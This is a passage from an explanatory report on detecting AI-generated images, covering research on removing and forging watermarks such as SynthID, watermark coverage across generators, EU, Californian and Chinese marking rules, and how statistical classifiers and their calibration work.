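These arguments don't establish how hard a particular mark is to remove in practice, and the evidence on that is not encouraging for designers. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* reports that the winner of a 2024 removal contest at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, stripped a variety of watermarks while keeping image quality high. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the deployed SynthID mark from all 20 images in a small test without obvious damage.

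An attacker who removes a watermark usually wants the picture to pass as an ordinary one. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) argue that removal fails if it leaves recognisable traces of its own. They tested five removal methods on 150 marked images each. For every result, they checked whether the decoder could no longer detect the mark, whether the picture was still close to its source by a standard similarity score, and whether it went undetected by a classifier trained to recognise the traces of that removal method.

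Of the 750 images, 547 had lost the watermark, 520 were close enough to the source, and 317 met both conditions. Researchers usually test only for these two. Only one of the 317 also escaped the classifier. It came from a method based on *Watermarks in the Sand*, which removed the watermark from all 150 of its images but kept only 64 of them close enough to the source.

In a larger test with six removal methods, the classifiers caught at least 99% of altered images at a false positive rate of about 1%. Goonatilake and Ateniese checked that the classifiers were not relying on irrelevant clues such as file size, which partly separated altered from unaltered images for one method. When they saved every image in a format that gives all files the same size, the classifier did just as well.

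Each classifier was trained on many examples of the removal method it was meant to detect, so the results may not carry over to a new method. Compression also weakens the traces. In a separate test, the heaviest compression cut the detection rate for one method to about 75%. All 750 images carried a starting-noise watermark, so the one-in-750 figure doesn't apply directly to SynthID.

A 1% false positive rate is also high for pictures in circulation. Suppose one in a thousand pictures on a website has had a watermark removed. Among a million pictures, the classifier would correctly flag about 990 and wrongly flag about 9,990, so only 9% of its flags would be correct. The classifier could help an investigator who already has a reason to suspect a picture, but a platform could not use it to label everything.

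Goonatilake and Ateniese prove that, under idealised conditions, a removal method could leave no traces, producing images that match ordinary ones exactly. It would have to keep the content and replace the remaining detail with detail that is statistically right for that kind of picture. None of the methods they tested could do this.

### Why forgery is worse

Removing a watermark only adds a fake to the many images whose origin the decoder can't determine. Forging a watermark makes the decoder return a false positive, and positives are the results people have most reason to trust.

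The most serious use of a forged watermark is to discredit a genuine photograph. If someone adds a watermark to a picture of a real crime and a trusted tool then labels it AI-generated, the culprit can dismiss the picture on what looks like technical evidence. *Reject and Report* (2026) connects this with the *liar's dividend*, the advantage that dishonest people gain when the public knows that convincing fakes exist. A forger can also add a company's watermark to an offensive picture so that the company's generator appears to have made it, or use the watermark's payload to incriminate a particular customer.

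A low false positive rate does not protect against forgery, because the rate holds only for pictures that resemble those in the calibration set, and forged pictures do not.

### Copying a mark from one picture to another

A forger doesn't need to understand a mark to copy it. With a post-hoc watermark, the forger can estimate the residual, the faint image of the changes, and add it to another picture. Dong, Li and Wang (2026), in *Residual Transferability in Neural Image Watermarking*, measured how well this could work for five trained watermarks. They used exact residuals, averaged over 100 pictures with the same message, and added them to 100 unrelated pictures. If $\bar a$ is the share of message bits that the decoder then reads correctly, the score is

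$$RT=\max(2\bar a-1,\,0)$$

so guessing scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1. Three systems, called CIN, VINE and MBRS, scored between 0.98 and 1.00. HiDDeN scored 0.28, which means that the decoder read 64% of the bits correctly, and a system called RivaGAN scored 0.08. A real forger usually lacks the originals and has to estimate the residual, so these scores measure the weakness of the watermark rather than the success of a particular attack.

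The encoders in the systems with high scores had learned to add much the same pattern for a given message whatever the picture shows, as the simple correlation scheme does. HiDDeN mixes the message with local features of the picture, and RivaGAN adapts its pattern to the content. When Dong and colleagues removed these mechanisms, the marks became much easier to copy.

*Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* finds that robust training can make forgery easier, even for someone with only one marked image, because a decoder trained to read a message through heavy noise also becomes better at reading it from the residual alone. Dong and colleagues, however, found that common differences in training do not explain the large gaps between systems. The two findings are compatible, since robust training may make any one design easier to forge while the choice of design matters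 more.

In-generation watermarks can be forged too. An attacker who can approximately run a diffusion model backwards can recover the starting noise that holds the mark, without being able to read the mark itself. *Reject and Report* notes that one marked image and a substitute model are enough to copy the mark to another image. *PP-Mark* (2026) tested this kind of forgery on 100 pairs of images, at a threshold that wrongly accepted 1% of ordinary images. The decoder accepted 92% to 97% of forgeries for Tree-Ring and all of them for Gaussian Shading. Gaussian Shading's proof that nobody can tell marked images from unmarked ones therefore doesn't mean the mark can't be copied.

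### Tying the mark to its picture

Most proposed defences make the mark depend on the picture that carries it. Dong and colleagues suggest CoverLock, an addition to existing systems that computes a string of bits from the picture's content and uses it to scramble the message. The encoder flips each message bit where the content string has a 1, so if the message is 1011 and the content string is 0110, it hides 1101. The decoder recomputes 0110 from the marked picture and flips the same bits back.

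If a forger copies the hidden string 1101 to another picture, whose content string is 1010, the decoder gets 0111. Only two of the four bits match the original message, which is no better than guessing. CoverLock reduced the average success rate of two forgery methods against CIN, VINE and MBRS to below 0.25%.

The content string has to stay the same when someone compresses or crops the picture, but differ between pictures. These requirements conflict because a string that survives ordinary edits may also survive a small but important change, such as a different face in a crowd. The defence is therefore likely to be weakest when the forged picture closely resembles the marked one.

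*Beyond Detection* (2026) applies a similar idea to Gaussian Shading. Making the message depend on the picture's content reduced the share of bits that the decoder read correctly in forged pictures from 99.7% to 49.6%. *Reject and Report* proposes a watermark that makes a forgery evident, so the decoder can report it instead of failing to find a valid mark.

PP-Mark is meant for public checking, where attackers can freely study the verifier. In its test, it accepted less than 1% of forgeries, about the same rate as for ordinary pictures. But those forgeries came from attacks on Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, and an attack designed for PP-Mark might succeed more often.

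Google's published comparison of SynthID with other watermarks doesn't cover forgery, so it doesn't measure how well SynthID's picture-specific patterns resist copying. As a further safeguard, Gowal and colleagues suggest that the company store a compact fingerprint of every picture it generates and accept a watermark as genuine only if the picture also matches a stored fingerprint. A real photograph with a forged mark would normally fail this test, because the company never generated it.

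Storing fingerprints for billions of pictures is expensive, and accidental matches become more common as the collection grows. Gowal and colleagues therefore expect companies to keep fingerprints only for a limited time. Once a fingerprint expires, the company can no longer use it to tell a genuine old mark from a forged one.

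## Generated pictures that carry no readable mark

A watermark decoder cannot identify a generated picture that was never marked. The detection rates for SynthID-O and competing watermarks count only pictures that an encoder had marked. Estimating how many of all generated pictures a decoder would find also requires its *coverage*, the share of AI-generated images in circulation that carry a watermark the decoder can read.

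### Coverage limits recall

If $c$ is the coverage and $t$ is the true positive rate on marked pictures, the decoder's recall over all AI-generated images is

$$R = c \times t$$

In Google's test, SynthID-O's decoder detected 99.98% of marks after everyday edits of random strength. If 40% of generated pictures carried that mark, recall would be 0.40 × 0.9998, or 39.99%. Out of 10,000 generated pictures, the decoder would find 3,999 and miss 6,001, and only one of the missed pictures would have a mark. (The formula ignores lucky hits. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the decoder would also flag about six of the 6,000 unmarked pictures by accident.)

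If compression makes an image's watermark unreadable, the image still counts towards coverage, because an encoder added the mark and the decoder looks for marks of that kind. The damage lowers only $t$, since lowering coverage as well would count the same lost image twice.

When a decoder is already this accurate, increasing coverage helps far more than improving the decoder. Out of every 10,000 generated pictures, a perfect decoder would detect one more, while one more percentage point of coverage would add 100 detections. A watermark with a true positive rate of only 85% would still allow more pictures to be detected than SynthID-O does if half of all generated pictures carried it, because its recall would be 42.5%.

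Coverage also differs between collections of pictures. Someone who wants to deceive people can choose a generator that adds no watermark. Suppose 80% of 9,000 harmless generated pictures carry a mark, but only 20% of 1,000 deceptive ones do. Overall coverage is 74%, but for a fact-checker who sees mostly deceptive pictures, it is closer to 20%.

### Who adds a watermark

The number of items with Google's SynthID mark has grown quickly. Kohli and Richardson put it at over 20 billion in November 2025. By 19 May 2026, Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, and in October Constantin reported more than 180 billion. The last two figures imply that Google marked roughly 570 million a day over the summer.

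These totals aren't enough to calculate what share of generated pictures carry a mark. That would also require a count of the unmarked ones, including those that people make on their own computers and no company sees. Google also marks pictures that its AI has only edited, so the 180 billion may include many retouched photographs.

SynthID has spread beyond Google. OpenAI announced on 19 May 2026 that it was adding the watermark to images from ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* also names Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao as partners whose marks the public detector can read, "and soon, Apple". Coverage is narrower than this list may suggest. Nvidia, for example, applies the mark to output from Cosmos, a family of models that simulate physical scenes, mainly for training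 robots and vehicles.

Cao and colleagues say Meta combines visible and invisible watermarks across its services. Meta also runs a checker for pictures from its Muse Image models. According to Constantin, Reuters found in July 2026 that the checker missed some of Meta's own generated pictures after they were cropped.

### An audit of 50 generators

The best evidence about the rest of the market is from early 2025. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators. They made at least two pictures with each, one from the prompt "A PhD student" and one from a prompt for an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They searched the pictures for metadata and watermarks, and read the services' documentation and any public code.

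Nineteen of the 50 systems (38%) had a machine-readable mark. Most of these used metadata, which a screenshot removes. Only eight had an invisible watermark, and in five of those the researchers found it in only some of the pictures.

| Type of service | Systems tested | Any machine-readable mark | Invisible watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company running its own model | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Service using another company's model through an API | 15 | 6 | 3 |
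| Model or app hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Service using an undisclosed model under its own brand | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 50 | 19 | 8 |

Only Google and Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, watermarked pictures from their own models. Midjourney, xAI and Ideogram relied on metadata. ChatGPT, Adobe's Firefly and Runway used Content Credentials, the signed form of metadata. Craiyon added a visible mark but no machine-readable one, and the researchers found no mark in pictures from Leonardo's own model.

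The 16% is a share of services, so the share of pictures that carried a watermark could have been very different. If two services with a watermark had made 90% of all generated pictures, coverage would have been at least 90%. The researchers also could not rule out hidden marks that a company had neither disclosed nor provided a decoder for. The results are now old, and ChatGPT, one of the largest services in the audit, has since adopted SynthID.

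Rijsbosch and colleagues attribute the pattern to the companies' incentives. Customers often want pictures that show no sign of AI, and several small services removed their visible mark for people who paid. A large company has reasons to mark its output anyway. It may run a social network that it doesn't want filled with unlabelled fakes, and it may want to keep generated pictures out of its future training data, because training on them can make models worse.

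An invisible watermark lets a company offer pictures without a visible mark and still keep them identifiable as AI-generated. In August 2026, Google let users remove the visible mark from their pictures but kept the invisible SynthID watermark in them (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*).

### Models that anyone can download

Developers of *open-weight* models publish the weights, so people can run the models on their own computers. If a separate program adds the watermark, as with Stable Diffusion, these users can leave it out.

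Users can get an unmarked picture without trying to. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux models, both use a public watermarking library that is separate from their models. Developers who build an app around one of these models have to add the library themselves, and many don't. In the 2025 audit, DreamStudio, Stability AI's own service, produced watermarked pictures. But the researchers found no mark in pictures from three Stable Diffusion models and two Flux models that they used through the test panels on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

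Pictures made through a paid API may also lack a mark. Several services in the audit used models whose developers marked pictures made on their own sites, but the services' pictures had no mark or a different one. A developer can prevent this by adding the watermark before its API returns the picture, as OpenAI now does for supported images.

For downloadable models, Rijsbosch and colleagues would like developers to build a robust watermark into the model. App makers, who now have to add a mark themselves, would then get one by default and have to do extra work to remove it. Most of the apps that named their model used one from a handful of developers, so a few decisions could change the default for many services. Stable Signature works this way, storing the mark in the model's weights. Built-in watermarks would probably raise coverage much more among careless users than among determined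 ones, who could retrain the weights or keep using unmarked models they have already downloaded, which developers cannot recall.

### Older pictures and other gaps

When a company starts watermarking its generated pictures, the ones it made earlier remain unmarked. Suppose a generator has produced the same number of pictures every month for four years, and its owner began watermarking all new ones six months ago. Only one in eight of the pictures it has ever made carries the mark. New pictures probably circulate more than old ones, so the marked share of pictures in circulation would be higher, but a fake from before the watermark would still test negative if it resurfaced during an election.

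OpenAI, for example, began adding Content Credentials to pictures from its DALL·E 3 model in 2024, but it did not add SynthID until May 2026. A screenshot taken in 2025 of a ChatGPT picture has neither.

Some new pictures from participating companies also lack a mark. OpenAI warns on its help page that coverage can vary by product, model, file type and "export path", the way a picture leaves its tools. Google also leaves nearly uniform pictures unmarked.

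### One decoder for each scheme

A picture can carry an intact watermark and still test negative, because a decoder detects only the signal it was built for. In the simple correlation scheme, another company's random pattern would hardly change the score. Trained decoders have the same limitation, since each learns to read only its own encoder's marks.

Thomson, Doyuran and Burgess (2025), in *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content*, complained that "model specific" tools force people to use several checkers. The problem persists. An overview by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) covers separate tools from Google, OpenAI, Meta, TikTok and Nvidia.

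Even companies that use the same watermarking technology may not read each other's marks. OpenAI's checking page, like the Gemini app, recognises only its own company's SynthID marks, according to Simons. This restriction isn't technically necessary, because the public SynthID Detector reads both Google's and OpenAI's marks.

The choice of tool can therefore matter more than small differences in accuracy. Take 100 invented pictures, all generated: 30 from Google, 20 from OpenAI, 2 from Nvidia or Kakao, 13 from Meta and 35 from generators without a watermark. If every participating company marks all its pictures, coverage is as follows:

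| Tool | Marks it can read | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Google | 30% |
| OpenAI's checking page | OpenAI | 20% |
| Meta's checker | Meta | 13% |
| Public SynthID Detector | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao | 52% |
| SynthID Detector and Meta's checker together | All of the above | 65% |

If companies published their decoders, anyone could build a single tool to read all the marks, but the marks would also become much easier to remove and forge. A joint service like the SynthID Detector avoids this problem but makes everyone depend on the company that runs it.

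### Real photographs with a mark

People may also misread a positive result. SynthID marks pictures that AI has edited as well as pictures it has created, so a photograph of a real event can carry the mark. Suppose a reporter photographs a real flood and asks an AI editor to remove a lamp post. Many such editors generate a new picture that closely follows the original instead of retouching its pixels, and the company's encoder then marks the new picture like any other output.

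A SynthID watermark is good evidence that a file passed through an AI tool, but the tool may have changed very little. Simons's claim that the watermark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file is therefore too strong.

The White House picture that The Intercept examined in January 2026 shows why it matters whether AI altered a real scene or invented one. The arrest took place, and only the woman's crying face was in dispute. Gemini gave contradictory answers about whether the picture carried a SynthID mark. A mark would be consistent with an AI alteration, but it would be no reason to think that the arrest was invented, as someone might have wrongly concluded from Gemini's first answer.

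Adding tears to a face changes what a picture means, but a mark doesn't show whether the edit was that or a sharpening of the background. To find out what changed, an investigator needs the original file or another photograph of the same scene.

PPC Land reports that SynthID marks and Content Credentials trigger an automatic AI label on YouTube, and that uploaders cannot adjust labels applied this way. A creator who used AI for a small correction could therefore get a label that viewers take to mean "fake".

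### Marking rules in the European Union

Until recently, companies could decide whether to mark their pictures. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. Because it includes "manipulated" output, the rule also covers some real photographs edited with AI. It exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the input, but what counts as a substantial change is open to argument.

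The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for systems that reached the market on or after that date, while older systems had until 2 December to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, amended the Act, and the law firm White & Case summarises the new dates in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL notes that content published before 2 August does not have to be labelled retroactively.

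The Act doesn't specifically require watermarks, and its preamble lists metadata, cryptographic methods, logging and stored fingerprints as other possible techniques. The accompanying code of practice is stricter. According to PPC Land, it requires at least two layers of marking for images, and its signatories must make their detection systems work together by 2 February 2027. If they succeed, each checking tool will be able to read more of the existing marks, so coverage will rise even if generators don't mark any more pictures.

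But the code is voluntary. The signatory list of the European Commission (2026), updated on 18 November, includes 103 providers, among them Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs. Midjourney, xAI, Adobe, Stability AI and Apple are not on it. These companies still have to obey the Act and may mark their pictures in other ways, so their absence doesn't prove they are breaking the law. The main advantage of signing, according to the European Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* (2026), is that regulators will focus on whether a company follows the code.

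Article 50 applies to open-source systems, but the Act puts the marking duty on whoever provides the finished system, such as an app or website. Developers who publish only a model and people who use one at home don't have this duty. It therefore often falls on small app makers, who are the least likely to have their own watermark. Many are also hard for European regulators to reach. Of the 40 systems that Rijsbosch and colleagues found through search engines and app stores, only three had a provider listed in an EU country.

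It will also be hard to tell how well the marks work. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), which is mainly about text, points out that Article 50 doesn't require a common test, an independent audit, or a means of detection that the provider doesn't control. A provider could therefore add a mark that fails after a simple crop, and outsiders might not find out until a fake had spread.

### California and China

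*SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking research and policy, singles out California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) among US state laws. The Act requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to include a hidden disclosure in each picture that identifies the company, the system and the time of creation. They must also offer the public a free tool for reading it. A second law, AB 853, postponed the Act's start from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026.

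The California law requires each provider's tool to recognise only that provider's own content, so a company can comply with a mark that no one else's tool can read. The law's million-user threshold also excludes small services and individuals running downloaded models.

China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require a visible label on generated pictures that could mislead the public, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that names the provider. They encourage but don't require digital watermarks, so a picture can comply fully and still have no watermark in its pixels for a decoder to find. Cropping off the visible label and taking a screenshot removes both required labels.

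## How statistical classifiers recognise generated pictures

A classifier looks for traces that generators leave unintentionally, so it can check pictures without a watermark, which a watermark decoder cannot identify as generated. Many of these traces come from the way generators enlarge a picture.

### Traces of upsampling

Most generators start with a small grid of numbers and enlarge it in stages to the size of the finished picture, a process called *upsampling*. The simplest method doubles the grid's width and height by copying each value into a 2-by-2 block. The network then applies a small filter, which does the same arithmetic at every position.

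For example, one row of the grid might hold the values 10, 20, 50 and 40. Copying turns it into 10, 10, 20, 20, 50, 50, 40, 40. If the filter then replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, the six middle values become 12.5, 17.5, 27.5, 42.5, 47.5 and 42.5, and the steps between them are 5, 10, 15, 5 and −5. The second step, 10, is exactly the average of the steps on either side of it, and so is the fourth, 5. Every second step follows this rule whatever the starting values are, but nothing forces the steps in a photograph to follow it.

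Real generators apply many filters with other operations in between, so the rule is no longer exact. But neighbouring pixels still depend on each other in a pattern that repeats at regular distances, and a Fourier transform shows this repetition as sharp peaks. *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (2023) reports peaks at multiples of 1/4 wave per pixel for two diffusion models that enlarge their internal grid fourfold, and at multiples of 1/8 for a model that enlarges it eightfold.

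An experiment supports the view that upsampling causes these traces. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020) compared three versions of one GAN that differed only in how they upsampled. The smoother methods left weaker traces.

Not every generator leaves clear peaks. *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (2022) describes a grid-like pattern in the spectrum of pictures from one diffusion model, a very subtle one in those from Stable Diffusion and none in those from two other models. A spectrum without peaks can still differ from that of a natural picture. In natural pictures, the strength of the waves falls as they get finer, roughly in proportion to $1/f^{\alpha}$, where $f$ is the frequency and $\alpha$ sets how fast the strength falls. According to *DiffusionPrint* (2026), fully generated pictures depart from this rule at medium and high frequencies.

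These traces come from the network that produces the pixels, so they can also appear in pictures of real scenes. *Beyond Spectral Peaks* (2025) discusses "laundered" photographs, which are photographs passed through a generator's *autoencoder*, the pair of networks that compresses a picture and rebuilds it. They look almost unchanged but have traces like those in generated pictures. AI editors that rebuild the whole photograph can leave such traces too, so a classifier's positive result, like a watermark decoder's, doesn't prove that AI invented the scene.

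### Missing camera noise and impossible shadows

The pixels of a camera sensor differ slightly in sensitivity, so every photograph from that camera carries the same faint noise pattern, called photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU). A generated picture lacks this pattern because it doesn't come from a sensor. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026) mentions a detector that checks for this noise in a picture's simplest patches, where little else can hide it.

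Rebuilding a photograph with an autoencoder also weakens its sensor noise. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) reports that when an AI tool filled in part of each photograph, the camera's noise pattern disappeared from the background too. When the researchers pasted the original background pixels back, the pattern returned, and classical forensic methods could no longer detect the edited pictures. These methods had evidently been detecting the processing of the whole picture rather than the part the AI tool had filled in.

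Classifiers can also look for visible mistakes in a picture. *Synthetic Image Verification in the Era of Generative AI* (2024) lists asymmetric faces, wrong perspective and odd shadows as examples, and describes a classifier that checks lines, perspective and how shadows relate to objects. A wrong shadow survives compression that removes faint pixel traces. But better generators make fewer such mistakes, and those that remain tend to be small and scattered.

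### Learning from pixels, frequencies and neighbours

In the most direct design, a convolutional network learns which traces are useful. It passes small learned filters over the picture, applies further filters to the results, and combines the outputs into one score. Wang and colleagues built their 2019 classifier, often called CNNDetection, from ResNet-50, a standard network for recognising objects. They trained it on 720,000 images, half of them generated by a GAN called ProGAN and half photographs from ProGAN's training data.

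Blurring or compressing many of the training images at random also improved detection of pictures from another GAN. Average precision rose from 72% to 88%, even though the test pictures were unaltered. Training on altered images probably kept the network from relying on the most fragile traces of ProGAN.

Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, investigated what a network of this kind learns. In a test with a diffusion model, it correctly labelled 99.6% of the real pictures but only 3% of the generated ones. It had learned to find GAN traces and label everything else "real", so they call the real class a "sink". A low score from such a classifier means only that it found no familiar trace.

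Other classifiers receive frequencies instead of pixels. FreqDetect, which Guo and colleagues included in their benchmark, converts a picture to grey and uses JPEG's transform to measure the amounts of coarse and fine patterns. It then applies logistic regression, which multiplies each amount by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score. In *LAID*, Chivaran and Ni (2025) gave the Fourier transform to small neural networks as if it were a picture. They wanted classifiers that need little enough computation to check the billions of pictures that people post every day.

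An early frequency classifier by Durall and colleagues reduced each picture to a single curve of signal strength against frequency. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), they also proposed a training penalty that pushes a generator to match the spectra of real images. Developers can therefore reduce the spectral differences this classifier relies on, whereas a company that uses a watermark wants its signal to remain detectable.

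Frequency patterns also vary a lot between generators. In *Rethinking the Up-Sampling Operations in CNN-based Generative Network for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for a more common trace in the relation between adjacent pixels. Their method, NPR (neighbouring pixel relationships), divides the picture into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels and subtracts the first pixel of each block from all four. A block with the values 120, 121, 119 and 122 becomes 0, 1, −1 and 2, and making the block 50 levels darker doesn't change these differences. The subtraction removes most of the scene and keeps the fine differences that upsampling affects. A small network then classifies the result. Tan and colleagues trained it only on ProGAN images of cars, cats, chairs and horses, and tested it on 28 generators, including diffusion models.

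### Features from a larger model

Classifiers trained on one generator's pictures often label other generators' pictures as real. Ojha and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using features that had not been trained to separate real from fake. Their classifier, UnivFD, passes each picture through CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP describes the picture with 768 numbers. UnivFD leaves CLIP unchanged and trains only one layer, which computes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a score.

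Another version needed no further training. It stored the CLIP descriptions of known real and generated pictures and gave each new picture the label of its closest match. Both versions recognised pictures from unfamiliar kinds of generator much better than CNNDetection did. The CLIP encoder's training seems to matter, because an encoder trained on the much smaller ImageNet collection did not work.

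A recent classifier of this type, FOX, uses DINOv3, an encoder trained on images without captions. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026) reports that DINOv3's features carried over to new generators better than those of the other encoders compared. The researchers adapted DINOv3 to the task only briefly and picked the version that did best on a separate collection of pictures. Without such limits, an encoder tends to memorise the fingerprints of the generators in its training set.

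### Rebuilding the picture, or asking a chatbot

*AEROBLADE* (2024) describes a method that passes a picture through a generator's autoencoder and measures how much the picture changes. A picture made with a similar autoencoder should change little, while a photograph loses some detail that the autoencoder can't reproduce. The method tries three autoencoders and uses the smallest change as its score. The autoencoder that produces the smallest change also indicates which generator made the picture.

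Testing how accurately a picture can be rebuilt needs no training on examples, but someone still has to choose the error below which a picture counts as generated. A photograph of a clear sky is also easy to rebuild, so a small error alone doesn't prove that a picture is generated.

People can also ask a multimodal language model, a chatbot that accepts images, whether a picture is real. The wording of the prompt matters. *Generalizable Detection of AI Generated Images with Large Models* (2026) tested six descriptions of the model's role and seven versions of the question on 2,500 pictures to find the best combination.

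*Beyond Generation* tested six such models on portraits. The best, GPT-5.2, averaged 78.8% accuracy, and the reasons it gave included odd geometry, unnatural texture and blurred backgrounds. *Beyond Generation* also reports that Gemini's accuracy was about 10% lower on pictures with an intact SynthID mark than on copies in which the researchers had disrupted it, so Gemini was probably not reading the watermark. Disrupting the mark involved partly regenerating the pictures with another model, which may have made the copies easier to spot.

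One researcher checked a small sample of the chatbots' reasons and found none invented. But a reasonable explanation may not describe how a model reached its answer. In FOX, a classifier decides first, and a separate language model then receives the verdict and writes an explanation to support it. According to Giakoumoglou and colleagues, general-purpose chatbots are also less accurate than specialised classifiers.

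### MAFDNet, step by step

MAFDNet, a classifier from November 2026, combines several of these ideas in a network with only about a million learned weights. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, trained it on 12,660 pictures, half real and half from 26 recent generators. The classifier processes the central 256 by 256 pixels of a picture in two branches.

The spatial branch first calculates different versions of the piece that bring out faint detail. One is the *local residual*, the image minus its local average:

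$$r_l = x-\text{Avg}_{3\times 3}(x)$$

Here $x$ is the image, and $\text{Avg}_{3\times 3}$ replaces each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 square around it. Take a pixel with the value 130 in this square:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 126 | 128 | 127 |
| 125 | 130 | 128 |
| 124 | 126 | 129 |

The average is 127, so the residual is 3. If the whole square were 50 levels darker, the residual would still be 3. The residual therefore contains little of the scene's broad light and shade, which makes small irregularities easier to measure.

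The other versions work as follows:

- A resampling residual shrinks the image to half its size, enlarges it again and subtracts the result from the original.
- Colour differences subtract the red, green and blue values from one another.
- Eleven fixed filters respond to fine texture and sudden changes in brightness.

The developers chose all these calculations in advance, and training doesn't change them. Together with the original colours, the results make 39 numbers for each pixel. A learned convolutional network then detects patterns in these numbers at four scales. For each pattern, it records the average response and how much the response varies across the picture, giving 1,200 numbers in total.

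The spectral branch shrinks the image to at most 128 pixels on its longer side and calculates a Fourier transform for each colour. It measures the strength of the wave at each frequency, on a logarithmic scale so that strong waves don't drown out weak ones, and how abruptly the waves' *phase*, the position of their crests, changes from one frequency to the next. It averages each measurement over 16 frequency bands and, separately, over four directions, which gives 40 numbers per colour. Shrinking the image removes patterns that repeat in fewer than about four of the original pixels, so only the spatial branch can detect those.

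A final small network combines the two branches into one number $z$, called a *logit*. The *sigmoid* function turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives about 0.88, and a logit of −2 gives about 0.12. MAFDNet labels a picture "generated" if its score is above 0.5.

During training, the program adjusts the learned weights to reduce the *cross-entropy loss*:

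$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[y_n\log p_n+(1-y_n)\log(1-p_n)\big]$$

$N$ is the number of pictures, $p_n$ is the score of picture $n$, and $y_n$ is 1 if that picture is generated and 0 if it is real. A picture's loss is largest when the classifier is confident and wrong. For a generated picture, the loss is 0.11 at a score of 0.9, 0.69 at a score of 0.5 and 4.6 at a score of 0.01.

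In Ding and colleagues' tests, combining the two branches gave 88.5% accuracy, compared with 80.9% for the spatial branch alone and 70.6% for the spectral branch alone. Leaving out any one group of fixed calculations lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points, so the network apparently couldn't recover all of that information from the colours by itself.

### Why a score of 0.9 is not a 90% chance

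Training with cross-entropy pushes the network's score, which lies between 0 and 1, towards the probability that a picture is generated. At the lowest loss, 90% of the training pictures with a score of 0.9 are generated. This probability applies to the training mix, in which usually half of the pictures are generated.

Suppose a classifier trained on such a mix gives a picture the score $p$. If $\pi$ is the share of generated pictures among those people actually check, the odds that this one is generated are

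$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

If a classifier is calibrated on equal numbers of real and generated pictures, a score of 0.9 means the odds that a picture is generated are 9 to 1. If only 1% of the pictures it checks are generated, those odds must be multiplied by 1/99, which makes them 1 to 11. The chance that the picture is generated is then about 8%, not 90%.

Even this correction requires the score to be *calibrated*, meaning that it matches the true frequencies in the training mix, and new pictures to resemble the training pictures. Pictures from new generators do not meet the second condition. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, found that classifiers tend to give pictures from unfamiliar generators lower logits, so many fall below the cut-off even if they still score higher than most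 photographs.

Yang and colleagues corrected this by shifting all of a classifier's logits by one fixed amount, which has the same effect as moving the threshold. They used 100 test pictures to choose the shift that gave the best accuracy, rather than one that limited false positives. The average accuracy of one classifier, RINE, rose from 82% to 98% without retraining. The method needs a sample of the pictures that the classifier will be used on, and it can't help if real and generated pictures get much the same scores.

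The usual cut-off score of 0.5 does not guarantee any particular false positive rate. With that cut-off, MAFDNet wrongly flagged as generated 10% of the real pictures in its own benchmark, 26% in a second collection and 47% in a third.

Developers can choose a better threshold by testing several. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) tested 99 values on a separate set of pictures, chose the one with the best balanced accuracy and did not change it afterwards. But a threshold with high balanced accuracy can still produce many false positives. To limit the false positive rate, developers can set the threshold from the scores of real pictures, as for a watermark decoder, although the limit then holds only for similar pictures. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) shows that the best threshold for most detectors changes from one dataset to another.

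A classifier's developers must discover a signal from example pictures, and the next generator may not produce that signal. This is the main difference from a watermark, whose designers choose the signal in advance and can put the same one in every new generator's pictures.

### Learning the wrong difference

Watermark developers can train on the same picture with and without the mark, so that the mark is the only difference, whereas classifier developers usually train on photographs and unrelated generated pictures. If those two collections also differ in some irrelevant way, the network may learn that difference instead of how generated pictures differ from photographs. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*.

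A classifier can learn to sort pictures by what they show rather than by whether they were generated. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes*, trained a classifier on real photos of cats and generated pictures of dogs, then tested it on real photos of dogs and generated pictures of cats. Its performance dropped sharply because it had largely learned to tell cats from dogs.

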